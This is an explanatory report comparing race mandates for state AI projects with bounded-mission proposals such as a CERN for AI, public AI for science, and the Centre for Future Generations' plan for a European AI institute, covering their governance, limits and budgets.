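# State AI projects with limited scientific or defensive missions

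## What a bounded mission is, and what it is an alternative to

A bounded mission is a mandate that specifies what a public project must deliver and limits what else it may pursue. In AI policy, one such proposal is a shared research institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, though "CERN for AI" refers to several rather different plans. Others are government programmes that apply AI to a list of scientific problems, such as the Genesis Mission in the United States, and public work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, a policy its supporters call defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The alternative is a race mandate, under which the project must build the most powerful AI before any rival does, with no stated point at which it has done enough.

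### The basic terms, and why governments care

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers train a model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights until it performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable in existence at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI, measured in chips and hours of use.

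Governments treat AI as a security matter partly because it is dual use: the same system can serve attack and defence, or civilian and military ends. A model that finds a flaw in a program for its owner can also find it for an intruder. Compute gives governments a means of control, since they can license or withhold chips but cannot withhold ideas. A committee of the US House of Representatives wrote in November 2026 that Washington and Beijing both treat leadership in AI as "a national security priority", according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Washington had already acted on that view. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were offline worldwide because of the US government, not for any technical or business reason, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing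 Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Users abroad also lost access, which gives the middle powers, countries other than the United States and China with money and talent for AI, a reason to want their own institutions.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a race in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "No startup can handle superintelligence". The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the United States must reach superintelligence first.

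Aschenbrenner argues first from military power. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of a technological lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition used guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft to destroy that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If research speeds up as much as he thinks, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give the same advantage.

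He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the side that fell behind. Better sensors could locate its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Even a short lead might be enough, because once AI systems do AI research, each generation could build a better one faster. In this process, known as an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

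A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 and defined it as an advantage that gives its holder the power to achieve "complete world domination". Advocates of racing tend to use milder words. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives as one example "robust military superiority", a phrase used by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

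When Aschenbrenner wrote, Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he did not think the American lead was secure. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, so he thought it could build more data centres than the Americans. He also thought it could steal the key algorithms, or the model weights themselves, because security at American laboratories was poor. He warned that a dictator who got superintelligence first might never lose power, because robot soldiers and police would not mutiny.

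Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest when he uses caution as a reason for speed. He accepts that controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and that the leading state may have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or divert much of its compute to safety work. He argues that only a state with a comfortable lead, such as two years, can do this. If its lead is two months, it will keep racing for fear of what its rival is doing. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign one also sees what it would gain by breaking it. He therefore wants the democracies to win first and then impose rules on everyone else. His model is nuclear policy, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to build bombs.

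The conclusion is hard to escape if the premises are true, but the premises are less secure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Aschenbrenner answers that Beijing has yet to "wake up" to AGI, but he could use that answer to dismiss any evidence of Chinese indifference. His fear of concentrated power also applies to the winner he prefers. He trusts American checks and balances, which he says "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach (2026), *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). A mandate to stay ahead also doesn't specify when its managers should use the lead. An official who pauses for six months has to defend a shrinking lead, which looks like failure under such a mandate.

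### The Commission's recommendation and what became of it

Five months after the essay, the idea won the backing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it each year on relations with China. ThePrint describes the Commission as known for hawkish proposals. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, similar to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. With it, the Commission recommended that Congress authorise the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give goods in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority class for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill them ahead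 of all others.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. A commenter reproduced his remarks under *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, a forum post about the recommendation. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said the United States had to be the "first mover" and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch (Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025)).

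Kuiken also mentioned the Apollo programme. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell agreed that American leadership in AGI is vital, but argued that Apollo, as an effort of the whole society, would be a better model than the narrow Manhattan Project. Both precedents are an odd fit for the proposal. Each had a race behind it and a result that anyone could recognise. The Manhattan Project had to produce a working bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them home before 1970.

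The Commission's programme has something that resembles a result, since a state could in principle "acquire" AGI and stop. But the Commission defined AGI in one sentence both as systems "as good as or better than" human abilities and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is closer to superintelligence and would perhaps be met years after the first. The contracts were to serve "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", which a country can keep only by staying ahead of others.

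Two years later, there are few public signs of the recommendation. It does not appear in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), though the Commission put its advice on advanced technology competition with China in a classified annex that year. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's efforts to control the whole chain from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the main points of the report's 30 recommendations. Those on AI are security assessments for Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in sensitive uses, and a requirement that chip exporters show that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. The summary does not mention an AGI programme, but a news summary of 30 recommendations may well omit some.

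Aschenbrenner's plan went further than the Commission's contracts with companies. He expected the state to absorb the frontier laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028, which Dubach calls the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That forecast can still come true. The consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year studying how such a project might work or fail, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and laboratory executives. It concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that setting one up and securing it "wouldn't be easy".

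The thinking behind the recommendation has lasted longer than the recommendation itself. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), written by the Commission's own researchers, still described a contest that "will shape the global balance of power for decades."

### Five questions to put to a mandate

Whether a mission is bounded depends on its founding documents more than on its name. Five questions bring this out, and each of the later cases has to answer them:

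1. What must the project deliver?
2. What counts as finished?
3. Which capabilities are off limits?
4. Who takes part, and who sees the results?
5. Who can change the mandate?

To use two invented examples, a government could direct an agency to "find and fix flaws in hospital software by 2028" or to "stay ahead in AI".

| Question | "Find and fix flaws in hospital software by 2028" | "Stay ahead in AI" |
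|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | Repairs to software that hospitals use | A position relative to rivals |
| Finish | A date, but as yet no measure of success | None: a rival's next model reopens the contest |
| Off limits | Unstated; attack tools are the obvious candidate | Nothing, since any capability might affect the lead |
| Participants and results | Naturally wide: hospitals, software makers, outside researchers | Naturally narrow: what a partner learns, a rival may learn |
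| Power to change it | Unstated, and important | Unstated, and hardly important |

The hospital mandate is better, but only half bounded. It sets a date when funding ends but doesn't define when the work is finished, and there will always be more software flaws to find. The drafters would need a measure of completion, such as the team having examined the 50 most common patient-record systems and hospitals having installed the repairs. They would also have to decide whether the team may write working attacks to prove that a flaw is real, and whether it may train its own large general-purpose model if that is the quickest way to find flaws. Even if the project has a modest title, its limits are weak if the director alone can approve both.

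With "stay ahead in AI" the last question loses its point. Nobody will ever need to amend a mandate that already permits nearly everything.

The Commission has produced something close to each type. It described the participants in its 2024 AGI programme only as leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". The programme puts no capability off limits and has an uncertain end. A year later the Commission recommended a "Quantum First" goal of gaining an advantage from quantum computers in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. That goal has three named fields and a date, so an outsider could check in 2030 whether the country had met it. The commissioners justified it with the same fear of a rival moving first, which shows that the desire to win a race can lead to a mandate with an end. The goal is still not fully bounded, because the Commission set no limits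 on what else the money could be spent on.

### Three different things to limit

Arguments about bounded projects often go wrong because people use the word "limit" for three separate things.

A mission is bounded when a law or charter limits the institution's purpose. The limit restricts what the people who run the institution may spend money on, and a court, a legislature or a funder can hold them to it.

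A limit on the AI system concerns what the software itself can do, including what its makers trained it on, which tools it can operate, and what it refuses. An institution can have a narrow mission without limiting its AI system, or limit the system without having a narrow mission. Our hospital agency might find that a frontier model does its one job best, even though the model can do many other things. Conversely, an agency with a race mandate could build a narrow program that only designs chips.

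Limiting rivals takes treaties, export controls or force. The Commission's proposals on chip exports are one example, and the regime that Aschenbrenner wants the winner to impose is another. A bounded mission alone does not limit rivals. If a government founds the hospital agency, every company and foreign state remains as free as before to build the most powerful model it can. Supporters therefore cannot claim that such projects slow the race, nor can critics object that they amount to disarmament, unless the projects take away money, chips or people that would otherwise have gone into the race.

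### Why want bounds, and why doubt them

The main reason for a bounded mission is that a project that can finish has less cause to keep seeking more capability and control. If a project aims to lead a rival, every extra capability helps, and every advance by the rival is a reason for more compute, tighter secrecy and more control over the companies that employ the talent. The rival reasons the same way. *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (CBS News, 2026) reports analysts' fears that this kind of rivalry could lead the two countries to drive humanity "off a cliff". When the aim is instead a set of repairs, a manager who asks for ten times the compute has to explain which repairs need it. Some incentive to expand remains, because agencies that finish their work usually look for more, so it matters a great deal who can change the mandate.

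The main doubt about a bounded mission is that rivals may keep racing toward superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties applies here with some force: if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, a country that put its best people and most of its compute into hospital software would have chosen badly, however well it did the job. How much this matters depends on whether the bounded project is the country's only AI project or one of many, and in the United States private companies are racing anyway. A team that plans in 2026 to have hospital software safe by 2028 also has to guess how good attackers' models, which other people are building, will be by then.

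## CERN and the proposals named after it

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators near Geneva that collide subatomic particles at almost the speed of light so that physicists can study the debris. Twelve European states founded the laboratory in 1954. It now has 25 member states and cooperation agreements with more than 50 countries, according to *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026), the Geneva foundation GESDA's account of a visit there. CERN is an existing example of an institution with a limited mission, although its limits differ from those most people would expect.

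### Why physicists shared one machine

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, which had the money and the equipment. Hoos and Irgens point out in *The European Commission is playing with words* that no European country alone could rival the Americans or the Soviets. Ten countries could each have built a small accelerator, but some effects appear only at energies that require a large one. Accelerator projects have since grown, and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on CERN's Large Hadron Collider over a decade, according to Chatham House, a London think tank.

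CERN's founding was also political. Seifert argues, in an informal history presented as a patchwork of inferences, that American officials backed the laboratory for two reasons. In this account, they wanted to bring West Germany back into European science, and they expected a large centre without reactors to slow the spread of nuclear weapons while producing physics that Americans could use. If Seifert is right, CERN's limited mission was part of why the United States supported it.

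### What the convention permits

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971) sets out the limits and clearly answers four of the five mandate questions.

CERN must provide laboratories for research on high-energy particles and some cooperation outside them, such as training and theoretical work, but it does not have to make any particular discovery. Under Article II of its convention, CERN must "confine its activities" to these laboratories and this cooperation. The article also lists the machines by energy, starting with a proton synchrotron of more than 10 billion electronvolts.

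CERN's mandate limits the subject of its work but does not define when that work is complete. A single programme can end, and its members then divide any money left over. The organisation itself dissolves only if its members agree or if fewer than five remain. It has grown for 70 years under a clause that lets its council add any programme within the permitted field. The Large Hadron Collider needed that clause because it is not on the convention's list.

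CERN is to have "no concern with work for military requirements". Member states take part by right, and a new member needs the consent of all existing members. CERN must publish its results or make them generally available, though a member state may withhold its own information if it believes that sharing it would harm its security.

CERN's member states control its mandate, and the director-general cannot change it. Each state has one vote in the council, regardless of how much it pays. Routine decisions need a simple majority, but starting or changing a programme needs two-thirds of all members. Every member must accept an amendment to the convention in writing, so a single small state could stop the others from turning CERN to military research. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

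CERN's council sets contributions by national income and revises the scale every three years. Members pay only for the programmes they join, but each must join at least one of the basic programmes. A state can leave, but only at the end of the financial year after it gives notice, which keeps funding steady.

CERN's openness also has limits. Russia was never a member but had observer status, which the council suspended in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The council then let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expire at the end of November 2024. Physicists in Russia can still read the results, because CERN must publish them for everyone, but their institutes have lost their formal place in the experiments. Particle physics is among the most harmless kinds of big science, so an AI laboratory with members on both sides of a conflict would probably face more difficulty.

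### How the label spread

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has also founded AI companies, first publicly proposed a CERN for AI at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). He made the case that summer in a New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the hard problems in AI, and that companies preferred narrow ones, such as where to place advertisements. He envied physicists for their "ambitious, tightly defined projects" and for sharing their results with the world. He proposed a mission of teaching machines to read, which would require combining work on grammar, stored knowledge and inference that no single university group could manage.

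This was a limited mission, and companies overtook it. Marcus thought corporate research was unlikely to produce the breakthrough and described OpenAI, which had about 50 staff, as tiny. Within a few years, OpenAI and others had language models that could summarise a story and answer questions about it. An international institute with Marcus's original mandate would have had to close or find a new purpose before it was fully established.

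Marcus later revised his own proposal. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, published in October 2023, he argued for a CERN for AI safety on the grounds that companies still could not make their models stick to facts or anticipate harm. He remembered his original proposal as being about medicine, but the 2017 article mentions medicine only as something that machines with a better grasp of the world might later help with. He gave almost the same reason as before, that some problems are too big for one laboratory and not profitable enough for a large company.

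In Europe, researchers worried about falling behind took up the idea. Stix's (2021) survey of EU AI policy describes two open letters from 2018. One called for ELLIS, a European laboratory for machine learning. The other called for CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories across the continent, and had more than 1,900 supporters. The two groups later agreed to push together for shared computing "at Google scale". CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* says the idea has been a signature element of the network's vision since 2018 and calls for publicly owned and operated infrastructure. American academics proposed a version in 2022, when Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues published *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a Stanford blueprint for a Multilateral AI Research Institute.

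On 18 July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up the idea of a "CERN for AI" in her political guidelines. Less than two months later, the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, announced its own detailed plan in *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024). The Commission has since compared a series of supercomputing sites to CERN and has also set up RAISE, a programme for AI in science.

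Hoos and Irgens, who chair and vice-chair the board of the CLAIRE network (it now spells its acronym CAIRNE), object that none of the Commission's projects resembles CERN. CAIRNE has identified six attributes that it thinks made the laboratory succeed:

1. An international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies such as the Commission, and its money is public.
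3. Each member appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.
4. Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
5. People, money and equipment are concentrated in one place.
6. Scientists come for a time and then take what they have learned home.

The complaint about the Commission seems fair, since a set of supercomputers scattered across Europe lacks at least the first and fifth attributes. CLAIRE itself began as a plan for a distributed confederation, so its emphasis on one place is a change. But all six attributes concern how CERN is organised rather than what it may do. The list omits the restriction to one field, the ban on military work and the duty to publish, which are what limit CERN's mission. A treaty organisation with steady funds, a single site and two delegates from each country could have all six attributes and still have a mandate to reach superintelligence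 first.

### One name for several institutions

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects named after CERN. They include a public counterweight to AI companies, an international institute to test models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. In announcing a public debate on the idea, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy asked whether such a body should pool resources to train frontier models, apply AI to socially desirable ends, or do fundamental research, for example on safety. These purposes would need different mandates.

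A CERN for frontier AI would pool money and chips to train the most capable models. The version published by the Future of Life Institute (2024) would move all frontier training to one international facility, leaving only one frontier developer. MAGIC is a similar proposal for an exclusive international laboratory for advanced AI. Unless a rule required other developers to stop, such a project would add another competitor.

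A CERN for AI for good would apply AI to problems that markets neglect. It would need computers and data, but seldom the world's largest model. The closest existing project may be ICAIN, a network launched by Switzerland that pools computing power, data and talent from partners around the world. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that people call it a CERN for AI, even though it is decentralised by design.

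A CERN for AI safety would study models built by others. It would produce robustness tests, tools for auditors, and data sets for finding harmful biases, all of which Chatham House lists as goods that companies may undersupply. It could do this without training a frontier model, but it would need access to the companies' models and to details of how they were made.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has doubts about the name because it leaves important choices open. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* lists several, such as whether the project absorbs private development or runs beside it, and who gets to commercialise the results. He warns that different choices may lead to very different outcomes. Someone who supports "a CERN for AI" may want either more frontier models in the world or fewer.

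### Public AI for researchers

A much more specific proposal appeared in September 2026, when Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician in Montreal, published *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* as a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and mathematicians were arguing over how the company had obtained and released it. Koukoulopoulos (2026) calls for publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Every researcher would get free basic access, through a chat window or through agents that carry out tasks. Those who needed more would apply for large-scale computing and teams of agents, as astronomers apply for telescope time.

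Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons for not leaving this to companies. Some research uses sensitive, proprietary or classified data, and scientists need to know who is accountable if it leaks. Unpublished ideas are also sensitive. A mathematician who types part of a proof into a company's system gives the company the idea, and needs a guarantee that a later model will not reproduce it or build on it. Koukoulopoulos points to disputes over Navier–Stokes and over a recent result in group theory. The possibility of reuse is enough to damage trust, so he does not need to show that any company actually reused anyone's work.

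The third reason is that competition rewards companies for fast and spectacular results, while science also needs checking, credit and explanation. A theorem is most useful once other mathematicians have absorbed its ideas. His example is Julia Stadlmann, who worked for two years on the gaps between prime numbers and improved a record that had stood for more than a decade. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. He worries about what happens to young researchers when this becomes normal, though he does not want anyone to hold back the stronger result.

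Last, access is unequal. The Navier–Stokes solution came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than the one it sells. Only a laboratory's own scientists and the partners it chooses can use such models, which are not for sale.

These reasons support different kinds of institution. To address the first two, a public body could run an existing open-weight model on its own secure computers. The model might be somewhat worse than the best, but the data and ideas would be safe. Addressing the concern about incentives requires scientists to control how the system is used and how results are published. Only the complaint about unequal access requires a public model as good as the companies' unreleased ones, which is by far the most expensive part of the plan.

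The requirement to stay at the frontier also weakens the bounds on the mandate. The system's purpose, serving academic research, is narrow enough. But companies set the frontier and advance it every few months, so a public system that must keep up with them takes on the open-ended demands of a race mandate. A safer mandate would guarantee researchers a given amount of computing and a given standard of confidentiality, and would make parity with the companies a goal rather than a requirement.

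The proposal differs from CERN on secrecy. CERN does no military work and publishes its findings, whereas Koukoulopoulos wants a place where scientists can safely use confidential and perhaps classified material and keep their prompts private until they publish. These aims are reasonable, but they would need rules that CERN's convention does not contain, including on whether a weapons laboratory could apply for time. A general model for all the sciences would also be useful to someone designing a pathogen, so the charter would have to address dangerous requests even from accredited users.

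He looks to the European Union and Canada, which are drawing closer, for money. The day before his post appeared, von der Leyen had proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing, with up to half for public supercomputers, and the EU has larger plans. He accepts that public AI cannot stop companies from pursuing scientific results, but it would give scientists an independent alternative.

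### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison holds best for the economics of shared equipment. As in 1950, the machines cost more than a university can afford, and talented people move to where the machines are. CERN shows that governments can run a joint laboratory for decades without letting the largest contributor take it over. Chatham House notes that a treaty body funded directly by governments is also better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory.

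The comparison with CERN is weaker when it comes to what the laboratory produces. Discoveries made with a collider, such as the Higgs boson, have little military or commercial value, so CERN's members lose almost nothing by publishing them. An AI laboratory that published everything would release the weights of its models, which anyone could then use for any purpose. A ban on military work would also achieve less than it does at CERN, where controlling what the staff work on is enough. A model built for chemistry could help a weapons designer even if nobody on the staff had ever done military research.

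Physicists came to CERN because it had accelerators they could not use anywhere else. In AI, private firms already have the biggest computers and the strongest models, so a new public institute would start behind them. Chatham House expects that an institute for AI safety would depend on the companies for information, would often get it late, and might struggle to recruit people who want to work with the best systems. If it obtained copies of those systems, it would become another place they could leak from.

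Computing power, unlike a collider, can also be split up. Because chips come in units, an AI centre could grow much faster than the Large Hadron Collider did, but it has less need to keep all its chips in one place. Not every scientific problem needs the largest model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how governments can use control of chips to govern AI, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A public laboratory with a list of such problems could do excellent work with a modest computer. The case for one enormous shared computer depends on wanting a general-purpose model, which is where the companies are strongest.

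### Whether red lines should come first

Some people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI think these proposals are a distraction, because the version likely to happen would do little for safety. Their argument, which circulated in 2026, covers three versions. In the first, governments would pause frontier development and merge the leading companies into one project. This would help a lot by ending the race between them, but the companies will not agree to it. In the second, which has political support, Europe would found a new laboratory to train its own models. Without a pause, the laboratory would stay two or three generations behind, and adding a developer would not make the others more careful. In the third, governments would set up a centre for safety research, but no company would be obliged to act on its findings.

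These critics want governments to agree on red lines first, meaning binding bans on specified dangerous capabilities or uses. Governments would then set up an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The critics point out that governments have often worked in this order. For example, the treaty to protect the ozone layer began with a general agreement and became stricter as experts reviewed it.

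Their doubts about a merger look justified. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had long dreamed that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near (New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange). But he was asked only about a case in which the other companies were already willing, and the difficulty is getting them to agree.

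The argument for putting red lines first depends on two premises: a catastrophe could be only months or a few years away, and safety is held back more by a lack of enforcement and political will than by a lack of research. Without the first premise, slow institutions become worth building. By Seifert's count, CERN took about four and a half years from the first public speech to ratification, which is a reasonable wait if the danger is 20 years off. The first premise is also a problem for the critics, because a treaty with inspectors is slow to set up too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours such institutions but acknowledges that they may take years or decades to build.

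A safety laboratory looks much better without the second premise. Nuclear inspectors know what to look for because enriched uranium has measurable properties. An inspector deciding whether an AI model has crossed a red line needs a test for the forbidden capability, and someone has to invent that test. An inspectorate without good tests would probably be weak. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, goes further and puts international research ahead of rules.

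An IAEA for AI would track and inspect the largest data centres, but in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues from the Iranian case that this would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that training a model to a given level takes less computing power each year, so inspectors who watch only the largest sites will miss a growing number of dangerous models, even if they still catch the most advanced ones.

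Perhaps the best reply is that governments can have both a joint laboratory and inspections. In the Future of Life Institute's design, an inspectorate controls who may import large numbers of chips, while the joint laboratory does the frontier training and shares its models under the inspectorate's supervision. Countries would then have a reason to accept inspection, since it gives them access to something they want. The design is a better answer to the claim that a laboratory and inspections compete than to the claim that neither is likely soon, because it still depends on the political will that the critics find missing.

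The critique is convincing against a European catch-up laboratory that its backers present as a safety measure. It has little force against Koukoulopoulos's plan, which he proposes for the sake of science and can defend on that ground alone. The critics could still object that the plan uses up attention and money, but a science ministry that goes without a supercomputer is unlikely to spend the savings on arms control.

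## The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European AI institute

The most detailed plan for a CERN for AI is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), which the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in January 2025. It even specifies the number of directors and how many weeks a research team would have to defend its idea. The budget and general design come from an earlier report by four of the five authors, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024). The proposed institute would be public and devoted to making AI trustworthy, and it is also meant to be able to build the most capable AI in the world one day.

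### What the institute would work on

The institute's draft mission is "to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up applications that benefit society. The Centre chose general-purpose systems, which handle many kinds of task, because they were already matching specialised programs at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness. But nobody could explain how these systems reached their answers. Specialised models such as AlphaFold would still have a place in the institute's work.

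The institute would do research in four areas. Foundational programmes would study how models work internally, how to make their reasoning reliable, and how to design systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. Scaling programmes would turn promising methods into large models and build large datasets, such as anonymised health records. Applied programmes would produce tools for cybersecurity, laboratory robots or managing power grids. Hardware programmes would develop chips that use less energy, and security features that help outsiders verify what people use the chips for.

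The Centre for Future Generations' plan would reserve at least 25% of the institute's computing and staff budget for foundational work, because the Centre expects the money to shift towards projects with quick results otherwise. The plan sets no other numerical limit on how the institute divides its effort.

The institute would run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches, such as joining neural networks to formal logic. Juijn and colleagues did not want Europe to copy the American companies, which had years of secret experience and better computers. They also thought the companies were mostly imitating one another, so all of them would fail together if their common approach could not produce safe systems. They expected most of the institute's programmes to fail, and would be content if one in ten met its goal. Funding such risky work is the most attractive part of the plan, because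 a company that needs a product next year usually can't withstand the string of failures that a public funder can.

### Outside programmes and in-house teams

Much of the research would follow the model of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose and fund outside teams. At the European institute, a would-be programme director would spend three months refining a proposal with a panel of independent experts. The panel would then recommend whether to approve it, and the institute's leadership would decide. An approved programme would last five to seven years, during which its director could give grants to universities and companies across Europe.

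Some work does not suit a loose network, either because it is dual use or because, like training a large model, it needs people to work together for years. Full-time teams inside the institute would do this work, often at a secure site. Combining these teams with outside programmes also helps politically, because many countries can host a programme even though only one can host the central site.

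The leadership would place each programme in a lower or an upper security tier. Juijn and colleagues base the tiers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American think tank. The lower tier would meet levels 1 and 2, which stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The upper tier would meet levels 3 and 4, which stop criminal syndicates and most routine operations by the best state hackers. Only level 5 might withstand those hackers' top-priority operations, and the plan leaves it for later. But an institute that trained the world's most capable model would become a top priority for foreign spies, so it would need level 5 before the training began.

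### Who would govern it

Final authority would rest with a Member Representative Board made up of one political delegate from each participating country. The European Commission might also have a seat to break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer political delegates to scientists because AI is already a matter of geopolitics, and they fear that a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, whereas at CERN every state has one vote. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority of unspecified size. The board would appoint and replace the executive director and approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions", but stay out of daily management.

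Two boards of independent experts would advise the delegates. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institute still served its purpose, without influence from managers, and would publish parts of its audits. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on how far to scale up a programme and who should get the resulting model. It would also write a Safety and Security Framework with the leadership and audit whether the staff followed it. The framework's rules would tighten as models passed defined levels of capability.

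An executive director would run the institute with four others, one each for research, infrastructure, security and operations. The executive director could overrule and dismiss the other four.

### One decision, from proposal to release

Suppose a team wants to train a model more capable than any in existence. Its leader would go through the same three-month process as every other candidate. The expert panel, which the research director would have picked, could advise against the programme, but only the leadership could reject it. If the directors approved the programme, they would put it in the upper tier, assign it to an in-house team and give it a share of the computers.

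The training run would presumably be a "significant" scaling decision, although the plan does not define the word. The Scaling and Deployment Board would then give its view, but its power is unclear. Petropoulos and colleagues write in one passage that the member countries approve decisions that the board proposes, so the experts could stop a run by declining to propose it. In another passage they call the board's recommendations advisory, in which case the delegates could go ahead against its advice.

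The delegates would vote last. A group of countries with enough weighted votes could refuse, which would be easiest for the largest contributors and impossible for a small country alone. Countries that refused repeatedly would risk being suspended or even expelled by the members for deliberately obstructing the mission. The blueprint does not explain how to tell obstruction from honest doubt about safety.

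The delegates would have the experts' advice and the Safety and Security Framework to guide them. Under the framework, a model that reached a certain level in synthetic biology might need extra monitoring and better protection against theft. But the plan doesn't specify any finding that would bar the institute from training a model. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the delegates would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models. If the forecasts were wrong, the institute would find out only after training the model.

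The institute proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would at first publish the weights of its models. If a model were too dangerous for that, the institute would license the weights to approved companies in return for funding. If the danger were extreme, it would keep the weights and sell access through its own servers, which the Centre thinks could bring in more than the programmes cost. Limiting who holds the most dangerous models is sensible, but the institute might earn the most from those models.

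### What the money would buy

Juijn and colleagues based the budget on competitors' chip purchases. They expected OpenAI and xAI to have campuses with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips by 2025, and Google had ordered at least 400,000. They thought Europe would need about 200,000, on no more than five campuses, to be competitive by 2026. Most of the other costs depend on the number of superchips Europe buys.

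| Item | Assumption | Published cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at about €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | 28% extra within racks, 15% between them | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with the chips 80% busy | €1.5 billion |
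| Other operations | A lump sum | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.5 billion |

The stated assumptions actually give about €0.9 billion for electricity and €5.6 billion for connections, but the differences cancel out and the total is still €31.5 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* rounds this to €30 to 35 billion, which it says is a third of the EU's seven-year research fund.

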